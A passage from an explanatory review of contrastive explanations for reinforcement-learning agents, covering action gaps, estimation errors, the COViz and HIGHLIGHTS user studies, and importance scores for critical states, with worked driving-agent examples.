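
Two actions can also be equally good without being alike. Yau and colleagues found this with two taxi routes by comparing maps of expected states. They subtracted one map from the other and also displayed the overlap, which marks the states the taxi is expected to visit either way.

A passenger who prefers the other route learns from such a tie that the two are equally good, and a developer learns that the agent found both. But the contrast doesn't explain why the agent chose one over the other, because the two actions have equal values. The choice depends on how the program breaks ties, for example by taking whichever action comes first in a list.

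When two actions tie, splitting their Q-values by reward doesn't give a reason for the choice either, because the advantages of one action exactly balance its disadvantages. The minimal sufficient explanation described in the previous section requires a set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and no such set exists in a tie. A bar chart could still show a large gain in speed and an equally large loss elsewhere, and a viewer who notices only the gain would mistake it for the reason.

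### Why small action gaps are common

Exact ties are rare outside simple tasks, but near-ties are fairly common. The action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, tends to be small when the agent can easily undo a step.

Suppose that one of the available actions wastes a step, earning nothing and leaving the agent where it was. Its Q-value is γV(s), where V(s) is the value of the current state. If V(s) is positive, the action gap can be at most

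V(s) − γV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s),

because the second-best action is at least as good as waiting. With γ = 0.99, this is 1% of the state's value. If the agent instead has to step away and step back, it loses two steps and the limit is about 2%.

The gap also shrinks as the agent makes decisions more often. If each step is half as long and the discount rate per second stays the same, γ rises from 0.99 to about 0.995, which halves the limit on the gap. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) trained Atari agents that chose an action 15 times per second, and noted that each action has little effect on the game. In their simulated bicycle task, a step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 steps.

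The action gap is large only when every alternative is much worse than the preferred action, so one terrible alternative is not enough. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) gives the example of FrozenLake, a small grid game in which stepping into a hole is an irreversible mistake that reduces the future reward to 0. If an agent beside a hole has two safe directions besides its preferred one, the better of these will usually be its second-best action, and the gap may be tiny.

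A choice with a small gap can still matter in the long run because, as the same paper points out, small differences can add up if the agent keeps taking the wrong action. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects to the action gap because it measures the value lost by departing from the best action "just once", not the difference between two policies. The paper instead proposes a policy gap, the smallest difference in value at a state between the agent's policy and any other policy that acts differently there.

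### When estimation errors change the ranking

An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of its Q-values. Bellemare and colleagues show how errors in these estimates can hurt an agent, using an example in which it can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives an immediate reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a permanently bad state. They set the numbers so that eating once and abstaining from then on is slightly worse, by ε, than always abstaining. If the agent overrates eating by just over ε, it prefers eating and does so at every opportunity. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted return is then about 1.8ε lower than if it always abstained.

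In the driving example the gap is 1, so an error of just over 1 is enough to swap the two actions. Suppose the agent overestimates the speed reward for moving left by 1.1. Moving left now totals 12.1 and moving right 12, so the car moves left and its second-best action is moving right. Compared with moving right, moving left scores 3.1 more for speed and 3 less for the right-hand lane. The explanation is therefore reversed, and the agent now appears to give up the right-hand lane for speed. Overestimating moving left by 0.51 and underestimating moving right by 0.51 would also swap the actions.

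Only errors that differ between actions have this effect. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when AI agents that use software tools should act or step back, proves that adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the choice and all the differences unchanged. If the driving agent overrated all five actions by 10, its explanations would be the same. If no Q-value is wrong by more than e, a gap greater than 2e guarantees that the agent has picked the right action.

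Confusing two nearly equal actions hardly affects the agent's performance, because the mistaken choice is still nearly optimal. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that errors do most harm when they are about the same size as the gap in value between the actions and neither is small. But even a swap that barely affects performance can reverse the reason given in an explanation, and testing how well the agent drives would give little warning of this.

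A swap between second and third place is even harder to detect, because it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Designers usually judge an agent by the actions it takes and have less reason to check how it ranks the others. But the swap gives the user a different contrast. In the driving example, such a swap is unlikely because moving left is 4 points ahead of slowing down.

Recent evidence suggests checking whether a program ranks actions correctly. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) examined critics, networks that score actions, trained by comparing different goals for the same action. A critic could be very good at telling which goal an action served and still rank the available actions wrongly for a given goal. The clearest evidence came from a controlled problem and a simple maze, and the critics' scores are not ordinary Q-values. Still, the paper's advice to test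 a ranking by carrying out the actions applies equally to a program that uses a ranking to pick its counterfactual action.

### Possible repairs

One remedy is to require a minimum gap between the two highest Q-values, which removes ties and many of the cases in which a small error could reverse the explanation. Lu and colleagues explained states in which the highest Q-value exceeded the second-highest by 10% or 15%, as well as states in which the agent received a reward. A minimum gap can still leave near-duplicate actions. In the Gopher example, moving left scored 29% more than moving left and firing, so this pair would pass either threshold.

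Percentages are also a poor measure of the gap. In the driving example, 12 is only 9% more than 11, so the state would fail both thresholds. If the designer subtracted 0.5 from the reward at every step of an endless drive, with γ = 0.9, every Q-value would fall by 5. The agent would behave as before, but the two values would now be 7 and 6, a gap of 17%, and the state would pass. An absolute threshold based on the size of the agent's errors would avoid this.

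A more basic problem with a minimum gap is that a high threshold favours moments when the agent had no real choice, because the gap is large only when all the alternatives are bad. It would exclude close decisions between two reasonable actions, such as the one between the right-hand lane and speed, and those decisions are the reason the second-best action is a good contrast.

Bellemare and colleagues instead change the training to widen the gaps between the best action's value and the others. In one of their methods, advantage learning, each update also subtracts α(V(s) − Q(s,a)) from an action's value, where α is between 0 and 1. The subtracted amount is zero for the best action and proportional to the shortfall for the others. On 60 Atari games, this method did significantly better than the standard one on 37 and worse on one.

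If training reaches the exact solution, each action's shortfall is 1/(1 − α) times its original size. With α = 0.5, the value of moving left would drop from 11 to 10 and that of slowing down from 7 to 2. The ranking stays the same, and a larger error is needed to change it. But the Q-values of the alternatives no longer equal the rewards the agent would expect from them, so an explanation that presented them as expected rewards would exaggerate how much worse each alternative is than the best action. A designer could use these values to rank the actions and a simulator to show their consequences.

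Merging equivalent actions removes near-duplicates directly. *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019) proves that an agent can treat several actions as one with little loss of value if they lead to each possible next state with about the same probability. If a measure of the link between action and next state differs by less than ε across these actions, the loss is at most 6γε/(1 − γ)⁴. With γ = 0.9 this is 54,000ε, so the guarantee is of little use unless the actions are almost identical. Moving left with and without firing might not qualify, because firing can affect the gopher or the ground. The designer could still merge all the leftward moves by hand for the explanation, but this would hide why the farmer held back his strike.

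A more promising approach is to take the highest-ranked action that leads to a visibly different outcome:

b = argmax Q(s,a) over all actions a for which D(a*,a) ≥ δ.

Here D measures how different the outcomes of a* and a look after a few steps, and δ is the smallest difference that counts. In the driving example, D could be the distance between the two cars. The gentler move to the right would then fail the test, leaving the move to the left, which restores the contrast between speed and the right-hand lane. Last-state importance, which Amitai and colleagues used to choose scenes, would be unsuitable as D because it compares values, so two equally good taxi routes would score about 0 however different they looked.

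Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, combine the same two requirements but look for whole policies instead of single actions. They divide a grid into corridors and train a separate policy to follow each one. If the agent leaves the corridor early, the run ends with no further reward. If it reaches the far end, it receives the value of continuing optimally from there. They keep a policy only if its value is at least a chosen fraction of the optimum, and they prove that this calculated value never exceeds what the policy would achieve. The alternative lasts for the length of the corridor, so the agent does not undo it on the next step. But each corridor needs its own training, and the number of possible corridors on a two-dimensional grid roughly quadruples with each additional cell of length.

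With the simpler rule, the designer must still decide what counts as visible. If D measures only the farmer's position, moving left with and without firing count as the same, but if it also measures what happens to the gopher, they may differ. Sometimes no action will pass, and the explanation can then state that none of the alternatives would have made a visible difference over the next few steps. This is more informative than a video of two cars in almost the same place.

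The rule does not help with ties or unreliable rankings, since two routes can look different and be equally good. The explanation can then present the decision as close, for example, "Moving right offered more time in the right-hand lane, moving left offered more speed, and the agent rated them about equally." This description is still fair if a small error has swapped the two actions in the ranking.

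## How much do non-experts learn from seeing the second-best action?

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz in two experiments with people who knew little about AI. Participants watched videos that compared a driving agent's preferred action with its second-best one, then judged what the agent cared about. In the first experiment, people who saw these videos answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 31% of the questions for people who saw only the agent's own driving. People who saw the videos together with bar charts of the agent's expected rewards got 64% right. Participants saw no alternative other than the second-best action, so the experiments do not show that it is the best one to use.

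### The two experiments

Three agents drove on the simulated highway. They earned different rewards for the same behaviour:

| Agent | Lane change | High speed | Right-hand lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

For each agent, participants saw four scenes and then compared three rewards in pairs, choosing which of the two the agent prioritized, for example high speed or changing lanes. They answered three questions per agent, or nine for the three agents, and could look at the scenes again while answering.

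Amitai and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants received $3, plus a 30-cent bonus for identifying preferences correctly, and had to pass a quiz on how to read the display before starting.

In study 1, each person saw all three agents with the same kind of display. The researchers excluded 32 of the 147 participants for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. Among the remaining 115 people, 27 saw a plain summary of the four scenes, 30 saw COViz, 31 saw reward decomposition bars, and 27 saw COViz and bars together. Study 2 left out the plain summary. Its 49 participants saw each agent with a different display, so they could compare the displays.

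| Display | Accuracy (study 1) | Accuracy (study 2) | Satisfaction out of 7 (studies 1, 2) | Confidence out of 5 (studies 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0.31 | – | 5.4, – | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9, 5.16 | 4.04, 3.93 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06, 5.06 | 3.8, 4.02 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29, 5.04 | 4.03, 3.83 |

The researchers compared the groups with the Mann-Whitney U test, which is based on how often a member of one group outscores a member of another. In study 1, participants who saw the combined display scored significantly higher than those who saw only the summary (p = 0.002), only COViz (p < 0.001) or only the bars (p < 0.001). The reported U values imply that someone who saw the combined display would outscore someone who saw only COViz in about 81% of pairings, and someone who saw only the bars in about 76%, counting a tie as half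 a win.

Study 2 gave the same result, with p < 0.001 for both comparisons. Participants always saw the combined display last, so practice may have helped them with it. But practice cannot explain the result of study 1, where each person saw only one kind of display. Scores for the combined display were almost the same in both studies.

COViz and the bars did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). The paper reports no test of COViz against the plain summary, although that comparison would best measure the value of seeing the second-best action.

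### Did people do better than guessing?

Amitai and colleagues report that people did better than random guessing with either COViz or the bars. That claim depends on how many answers people could choose from, which the paper does not state. If there were two, guessing would give 50%, and people scored below that with both displays.

Participants probably chose from three answers, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) appears to describe the same experiments at an earlier stage, and its participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. The questionnaire from a related study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), has a third option too, "cares about both the same".

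By that standard, people learned nothing measurable from the plain summary, and they did somewhat better than chance with COViz in study 1. The evidence for COViz is weaker in study 2, where each person saw only one agent with it, so the average of 0.40 rests on about 147 answers. Random answers would give an average between 0.26 and 0.41 about 95% of the time, so 0.40 could be the result of guessing. That range assumes one person's three answers are independent, and it would be wider if they were positively correlated.

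Random guessing among the three answers may also be too low a baseline. No agent in the COViz studies had two equal rewards, so "indifferent" should never have been correct. (It was sometimes correct in the related study, which had a fourth agent that earned rewards only for the right-hand lane.) Someone who never chose "indifferent" and guessed between the other two answers would have scored 50% on average. Choosing "indifferent" one time in six and guessing otherwise would have lowered that to 42%, the COViz average in study 1.

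The people who saw the plain summary are a better benchmark because they answered the same questions about the same scenes. The COViz group scored 11 percentage points higher than they did, and the group with both displays scored 33 points higher.

### Why the combined display may have worked

Viewers of a COViz video have to guess which of the visible differences affected the agent's choice. The reward bars show how much reward of each kind the agent predicted, but not which events would earn it. One participant wrote of the two displays that "separately I was a lot more confused".

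The bars can mislead on their own because they combine the size of a reward with how often the agent earns it. Agent 3 earns 8 points for a lane change and 5 for each step in the right-hand lane. If it changes lanes on one step in four and spends half its time in the right-hand lane, it averages 2 points per step from lane changes and 2.5 from the right-hand lane. The bar for the right-hand lane would be taller, although each lane change earns more. A video that shows how rarely the car changes lanes could correct this impression.

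Septon and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained agents to play the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. An agent with unweighted rewards concentrated on ordinary pills, which are worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them. They watched each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games to decide what it really preferred.

Videos can be ambiguous too. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a video of it moving right could reflect a preference for changing lanes or for being in the right-hand lane. If COViz forces the car to the left and it comes straight back, the video is still ambiguous, because the car has returned to the right but has also changed lanes twice.

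Amitai and colleagues use this overlap to explain why the combined display helped most with Agent 1. They describe Agent 1's top priority as changing lanes, followed by the right-hand lane. But in their table of rewards, those are Agent 3's priorities, and Agent 1's top priority is the right-hand lane. The related study used the same three sets of rewards and called the first agent "The Good Citizen" and the third "Dazed and Confused". If the table is right, the combined display helped most with an agent that changes lanes mainly to get to the right, though the overlap could still make such an agent hard to understand.

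From the paper's description, people who saw only bars apparently saw them just for the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for both the chosen and the second-best action. The rise from 0.45 to 0.64 could therefore come from the video, the second set of bars, or both.

The second set of bars could matter a good deal. In the driving example, someone who saw only the bars for moving right (3, 4 and 5) might conclude that all three rewards matter to the agent. They could see the trade-off between speed and the right-hand lane only by comparing those bars with the ones for moving left. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars without a video would have separated the effect of the second set from that of the video, and might have shown that people learn more from a chart of the second-best action than from a video of it.

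### Ordinary moments are harder to explain

The four scenes that participants saw were far from typical, because the program picked the ones with the highest last-state importance. A passenger who asks about an ordinary moment would often see a less striking contrast.

Amitai and colleagues repeated the main study with scenes drawn at random from the agents' runs, so that common situations came up most often. When the scenes were informative, all the explanations helped and none was significantly better than another. When they were less informative, COViz alone and the bars alone were both less useful than "a coin toss", in the paper's words, and only the combined display did better. (A coin toss would be right half the time, so the phrase is probably loose. By that measure both had failed in the main studies as well.)

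This fits the earlier points about near-duplicate actions and quickly reversed deviations. The 42% therefore reflects how well COViz can do in well-chosen scenes more than how well it would do on arbitrary user questions.

### Evidence from other explanations

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars without any counterfactual video on 127 people for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Half the conditions showed still images with bars, and the other half showed short videos without them. They chose the scenes at random in some conditions and in others used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward.

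The bars improved accuracy in both settings (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway, p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). Choosing scenes with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without the bars.

In the highway game, participants saw bars for all five actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, they saw bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the game's actions are redundant. So people learned something from a decomposed Q-value even without an alternative to compare it to. The two games differ in too many ways for us to tell whether the extra bars in the highway game helped.

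People still had difficulty identifying an agent's preference when its rewards were close. One highway agent earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people who saw bars and HIGHLIGHTS scenes, 55% identified speed as more important, compared with 44% of those who saw bars and random scenes, 26% of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% of those who saw random videos. Both video groups scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so the videos may have misled people or made them think that the agent cared about both equally.

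There are two reasons to be cautious about the bars. Septon and colleagues trained the network's estimate for each kind of reward separately, as in the HRA method described earlier, so a bar may include rewards that the agent would never collect. They also suggest that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. Participants had to say which reward mattered more, and the chart had a labelled bar for each reward.

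Explanations ranked differently on another task, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). It asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, and 34.9% with a description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. Most of the latter's advantage over guessing came from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognise by its negative rewards. A description of the agent's next action (28.7%) and an image of the features that influenced it (22.5%) helped little or not at all. None of the four explanations included a counterfactual action, but the results suggest that a reward chart is less useful to lay people when it shows amounts and timing without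 naming the kinds of reward.

Seeing an alternative does not always help. *ACTER* (2024) describes a method that finds sequences of actions that would have let an agent avoid a failure. In its user study, some explanations included such a sequence and others only identified the actions responsible for the failure. The alternative sequences did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures better. Participants had to follow longer chains of events than in earlier studies, and each of the ten test questions had only one alternative sequence that would have worked.

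### People did not prefer what taught them most

In study 2 of COViz, 28 of the 49 participants (57%) ranked COViz first, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three displays. The combined display had the highest accuracy, but 26 participants (53%) ranked it last. Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload, and one participant called the combination "too confusing". The combined display was also always shown last, which may have hurt its ranking, since participants were already on their third agent and had more to read.

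Satisfaction and confidence ratings did not reflect the large difference in what people learned from the displays, either. In study 1, the plain summary had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7. People who saw only COViz got most answers wrong, but their average confidence in them was 4.04 out of 5. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence between displays was significant, so the ratings do not show that people preferred the summary.

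Other studies also found that people's ratings of explanations did not match how much they learned from them. Septon and colleagues found that the bars improved accuracy over HIGHLIGHTS videos without making people more satisfied or confident. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how easy or understandable people said an explanation was. For descriptions of the agent's next action, the more confident people were, the less often they were right. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which changed the state instead of the action, found that explanations helped people understand agents' strategies but left them unsatisfied. The better understanding did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

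In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, with ratings as a complement. A designer who relied on the rankings in study 2 would have chosen COViz alone and lost 23 percentage points of accuracy. Asking users whether they would rather see the second-best action, the worst action or one they choose themselves could be just as misleading.

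### Nobody has compared the three alternatives

The COViz results don't rule out that showing the worst action would work better than showing the second-best, or that showing an action the user chose would work better than either. No published experiment up to late 2026 seems to have compared the three for an agent's policy. The closest is *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), which varied the alternative in explanations of advice about exercise.

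To test whether the choice of alternative affects accuracy, an experimenter would have to keep the scenes fixed and change only the alternative. Running COViz once with each alternative would also change the scenes, because its ranking of scenes depends on the alternative. With the worst action, for example, it might select more moments when speeding up causes a crash, and any change in accuracy could come from those moments.

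Studies of user-selected alternatives need a further control. People who name an action have to think about the scene before they see the explanation, and this alone might improve their answers. In a fair comparison, everyone would name an action, then some people would see the outcome of that action and others would see the outcome of the agent's second-best or worst one.

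## What does the worst action reveal?

The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value in the state. Comparing it with the preferred action shows how much the agent could lose there through a single mistake. If the designer has split the Q-values by reward, the comparison also shows the kind of loss, which in traffic is usually a crash. But it does little to explain why the agent preferred its action to the other safe ones.

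### The hazard the agent avoids

In the driving example, the car moves right (total Q-value 12), and its worst action is speeding up (−4). Subtracting the Q-values for speeding up from those for moving right gives +2 for lane changes, −1 for speed, +1 for the right-hand lane and +14 for collisions, a net advantage of 16 that comes almost entirely from avoiding a crash. The minimal sufficient explanation also comes down to the crash, because the collision reward alone outweighs the only disadvantage. The explanation is that the car moved right to avoid a crash, although it lost some speed by doing so.

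The contrast with the second-best action, moving left, had a 0 in the collision column, so a passenger who saw only that contrast would not learn that the slow car ahead was dangerous.

Speeding up costs so much because the agent cannot undo a crash, as it can many other forced actions.

The 14 points don't show how likely the crash is. A guaranteed crash that loses 14 points and a one-in-ten chance of a crash that loses 140 would produce the same bar. A video of a single simulated run wouldn't show the likelihood either, because in the second case nine videos out of ten would show the car speeding up without crashing. The designer would have to run the simulation many times and report how often the car crashed.

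Some tasks have no disastrous action. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* describes a simple traffic light that can either switch or stay. A wrong choice does little harm because the light can return to its previous setting within three steps. In one state, the correct Q-values are −1,431.2 for switching and −1,438.0 for staying, a difference of about half a per cent. Here the worst-action contrast shows that the decision hardly matters. With more than two actions, the second-best contrast cannot show this, because a third action could still be terrible.

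### Two agents with the same worst-action contrast

Suppose a second agent drives the same car in the same traffic but cares more about speed. These numbers are also invented.

| Action | Lane change | Speed | Right-hand lane | Collision | Total Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Right | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Slower | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Idle | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
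| Faster | 1 | 7 | 2 | −14 | −4 |

This agent moves left, and its worst action is also speeding up. The two contrasts for each agent are:

| Contrast | Lane change | Speed | Right-hand lane | Collision | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: right against faster | +2 | −1 | +1 | +14 | +16 |
| Second agent: left against faster | +2 | +1 | −1 | +14 | +16 |
| First agent: right against left | 0 | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |
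| Second agent: left against right | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The worst-action contrasts are almost identical, differing only in the signs of two small entries, which would be easy to miss on a chart with a bar 14 units long. The second-best contrasts clearly show that the first agent gives up speed for the right-hand lane and the second does the opposite.

In the tests by Amitai and colleagues, the three agents had the same penalty for crashing, so a contrast dominated by the crash would have hidden the differences that participants were trying to find.

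Their reward bars covered only the three positive rewards, with no bar for collisions, and the agents earned nothing more once a simulation ended, as it normally does after a crash. A worst action that caused an immediate crash would therefore have had very short bars, and subtracting them from the preferred action's bars would have barely changed the chart.

### Finding the moments when a mistake is costly

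Researchers have mostly used the worst action to choose which moments deserve attention. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a trained agent could help another agent learn if it could recommend an action only a limited number of times. They scored the importance of each state as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. Clouse had introduced this measure in 1996 to estimate how confident a learner was. Torrey and Taylor calculated it from the teacher's fully learned Q-values instead, so that it measured what was at stake.

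In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for states whose importance exceeded a threshold usually helped the student a little more than giving it all at the start. In one experiment, early advice had no significant effect, while advice saved for important states did. Correcting only the student's mistakes in those states worked better still. The importance score measures how harmful a mistake would be, but not how likely the student is to make one.

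*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same score to choose which parts of an agent's behaviour to show people. The program ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps, each built around a moment when this score was high. Participants watched clips of two agents with different amounts of training and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one.

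In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but for all three in a second experiment with 48 people.

The highest-scoring moments in a game may be very similar. Amir and Amir therefore also tested a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. This helped people with the hardest pair, two agents that played almost equally well.

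These clips were chosen partly on the basis of the worst action but showed only what the agent did, so the experiments did not test whether people would benefit from seeing the worst action's outcome.

The scenes also reveal more about hazards than about goals. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) applied the score to two agents in a small version of Pac-Man. One had to eat all the ordinary food and lost reward for eating a special pill. In its important states, it was directly beside food, which Luss and colleagues attribute to the large difference between eating the pill and moving away. The other agent had to eat the pill and then hunt the ghost. In its important states, it was close to the ghost, where a wrong move could get it eaten. Luss and colleagues accept that such states can give users an idea of what a policy does, but argue that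 they are often not states the agent should aim for.

### High stakes without a hard choice

A state can have a high importance score even if almost any action would do. For example, if a lorry is travelling on the car's left and the other lanes are clear, moving left would cause a crash, but the other four actions are equally good. The table compares this state with one in which the car ahead brakes sharply and only slowing down avoids a crash, and with an empty road. The last row is the first agent's decision from the driving example.

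| State | Q-values of the five actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry on the left | 10, 10, 10, 10, −10 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Car ahead brakes sharply | 10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Empty road | 10, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving example | 12, 11, 7, 6, −4 | 16 | 1 | 5.6 |

The best-minus-worst score is the same in the first two states, although the agent has four good actions in the state with the lorry and only one in the state with the braking car. If the agent stays in its lane beside the lorry, comparing this with the worst action explains why it didn't move left, but not why it didn't slow down or move right, which would also have avoided the lorry.

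The action gap, the value of the best action minus that of the second-best, has the opposite problem. It is 0 beside the lorry, lower than on the empty road, so a program that used it to rank scenes would leave out a state where one wrong move causes a crash.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the best one and call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold, meaning that acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally. In the table, this puts the lorry between the empty road and the braking car, which seems about right. But a single dangerous action lowers the average less as the number of actions grows. With 200 actions, of which 199 are worth 10 and one is worth −10, the difference is only 0.1. Huang and colleagues divided their agent's steering into 200 actions, although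 several neighbouring steering angles would usually be dangerous together.

Under their other definition, a state is critical if the policy has low entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability unevenly over the actions. This definition can fail to identify the state beside the lorry as critical. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), the entropy is 86% of its maximum beside the lorry and 88% on the empty road. Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable in practice, partly because an agent that earns extra reward for acting randomly can raise its entropy in ways that don't affect its behaviour.

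*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the comparison with random behaviour to several steps. It defines criticality as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes n random actions in a row, which are harder to recover from than a single one. The paper also estimates a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take without losing more than a chosen amount of reward. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses.

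Amir and Amir acknowledge another weakness of best minus worst. When there are many possible actions, the agent may never seriously consider the worst one. Suppose the car could also switch off its engine on the motorway, and this would be worth −30 in every state. The importance of each state would then be its value V(s) plus 30, so the program would rank states by the agent's expected reward, regardless of how difficult the decisions were.

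In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) tested the score on whole runs. They collected runs from agents at different stages of training, ranked the runs by average importance, and checked whether the top five were good. They also tried multiplying each state's importance by a second factor. The most successful was the state's value relative to the final state's value, used as a measure of how close the agent was to its goal.

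In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the results were:

| Score | Average reward of top five runs | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Multiplied by decisiveness of the policy (low entropy) | 121.27 | 871 |
| Multiplied by closeness to the goal | 207.13 | 319.2 |

The runs ranked highest by best minus worst all reached the 1,000-step limit, which suggests that the spacecraft had failed to land. A spacecraft that hovers for a long time may spend many steps in states where a wrong move would have serious consequences. Weighting by decisiveness barely helped, although it should reduce the scores of states with several good actions, like the one beside the lorry. Weighting by closeness to the goal may have worked because it directly favours successful runs. In Acrobot, a simpler task, the two scores were almost tied, with average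 rewards of −69.0 and −67.8.

Clifford F and colleagues then took the best run under each score and generated alternatives by forcing a different action at each state and letting the policy continue. In LunarLander, all the alternatives to the run chosen by the modified score earned less reward, while some alternatives to the other run earned more. This shows that an agent can perform poorly through a long series of high-stakes moments. It doesn't test the worst action as a contrast, because the program didn't select the worst action when it forced a different one. The study had no human participants.

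### Unreliable values for untried actions

An agent learns mostly from the actions it takes, so it has little experience of the actions it considers worst. Its estimates for them may be poor, and a contrast with the worst action relies on these estimates.

*Evolution of Q Values* compares the Q-values that an agent learned for FrozenLake, the grid game with holes in the ice, with the correct values. Counting ties as correct, the learned values identify the best action in all 11 states where the agent is neither in a hole nor at the goal. They identify the second-best action in 10 of those states, but the worst in only 7. In the other four, the action with the lowest learned value is at most about 4 points better than the true worst action, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 100.

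In one state, a larger error in the learned values hid the danger of going down. The agent has holes to its left and right, and the ice makes it equally likely to move in the direction it chooses or in either of the two directions at right angles to it. It therefore falls into a hole two times out of three if it tries to go down, and one time out of three if it tries to go right. The correct values are 20.1 for down and 35.5 for right, but the agent had learned 38.0 and 40.6. An explanation based on the learned values would make going down look nearly as good as the agent's choice.

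Estimation errors can also make a state look hazardous when it isn't. Suppose all five actions in a state are equally good, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Best minus worst will average 2.3, even though the true difference is zero, because it is the difference between the largest and smallest errors. Best minus average will come to about 1.2, and best minus second-best to about 0.7. A program that searches thousands of states for the highest scores may therefore select some of them because of errors in their estimates.

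For safety, the most worrying error is the agent's failure to learn a hazard at all. If its Q-values for stopping and driving on at a red light are similar, neither the importance score nor the worst-action contrast will draw attention to the light. Amir and Amir similarly warn that a low-quality agent may not recognise states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred the high-importance clips only for the best-trained agent. One explanation Amir and Amir suggest is that the other agents' Q-values were less accurate.

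Simulating the worst action can correct an exaggerated value by showing what would really happen. To find a hazard the agent has missed, the program must also simulate actions that the agent rates highly.

### Does a disaster make any agent look good?

Almost any action looks sensible when compared with one that risks a crash. Suppose that a badly trained agent idled behind the slow car in the driving example, where moving right would have been twice as good. Idling still beats speeding up by 10 points overall, with a 12-point advantage on collisions, so an explanation could present the poor choice as a way of avoiding a crash. Slowing down and moving left would also beat speeding up. A company could use such contrasts to make its agent seem careful without saying anything false.

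Huang and colleagues' experiments provide some related evidence, although participants saw what an agent did in critical states, not what its worst action would have done. In the main experiment, 60 people judged two agents that steered a car on a highway, one with much more training than the other. They saw each agent in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute video, then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

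People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse agent than from the better one, a distinction the other groups did not make. But they were less likely than the other groups to take control from either agent in critical situations, so seeing the critical states also made them trust the worse agent more.

In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people invented sets of critical states from the game Pong. People trusted the agent much less when a set included a wrong action than when every action was correct, but not significantly less when a critical state was missing from the set. Their trust therefore depended on visible mistakes, which a contrast between the agent's preferred action and a disastrous one rarely shows.

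The objection has less force when the question is whether the agent is safe. A safety inspector needs to know which actions would be disastrous and whether the agent avoids them, and has less interest in whether it prefers speed or the right-hand lane. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, built a test around this comparison. They rank states by

rank(s) = max e(s,a) − min e(s,a),

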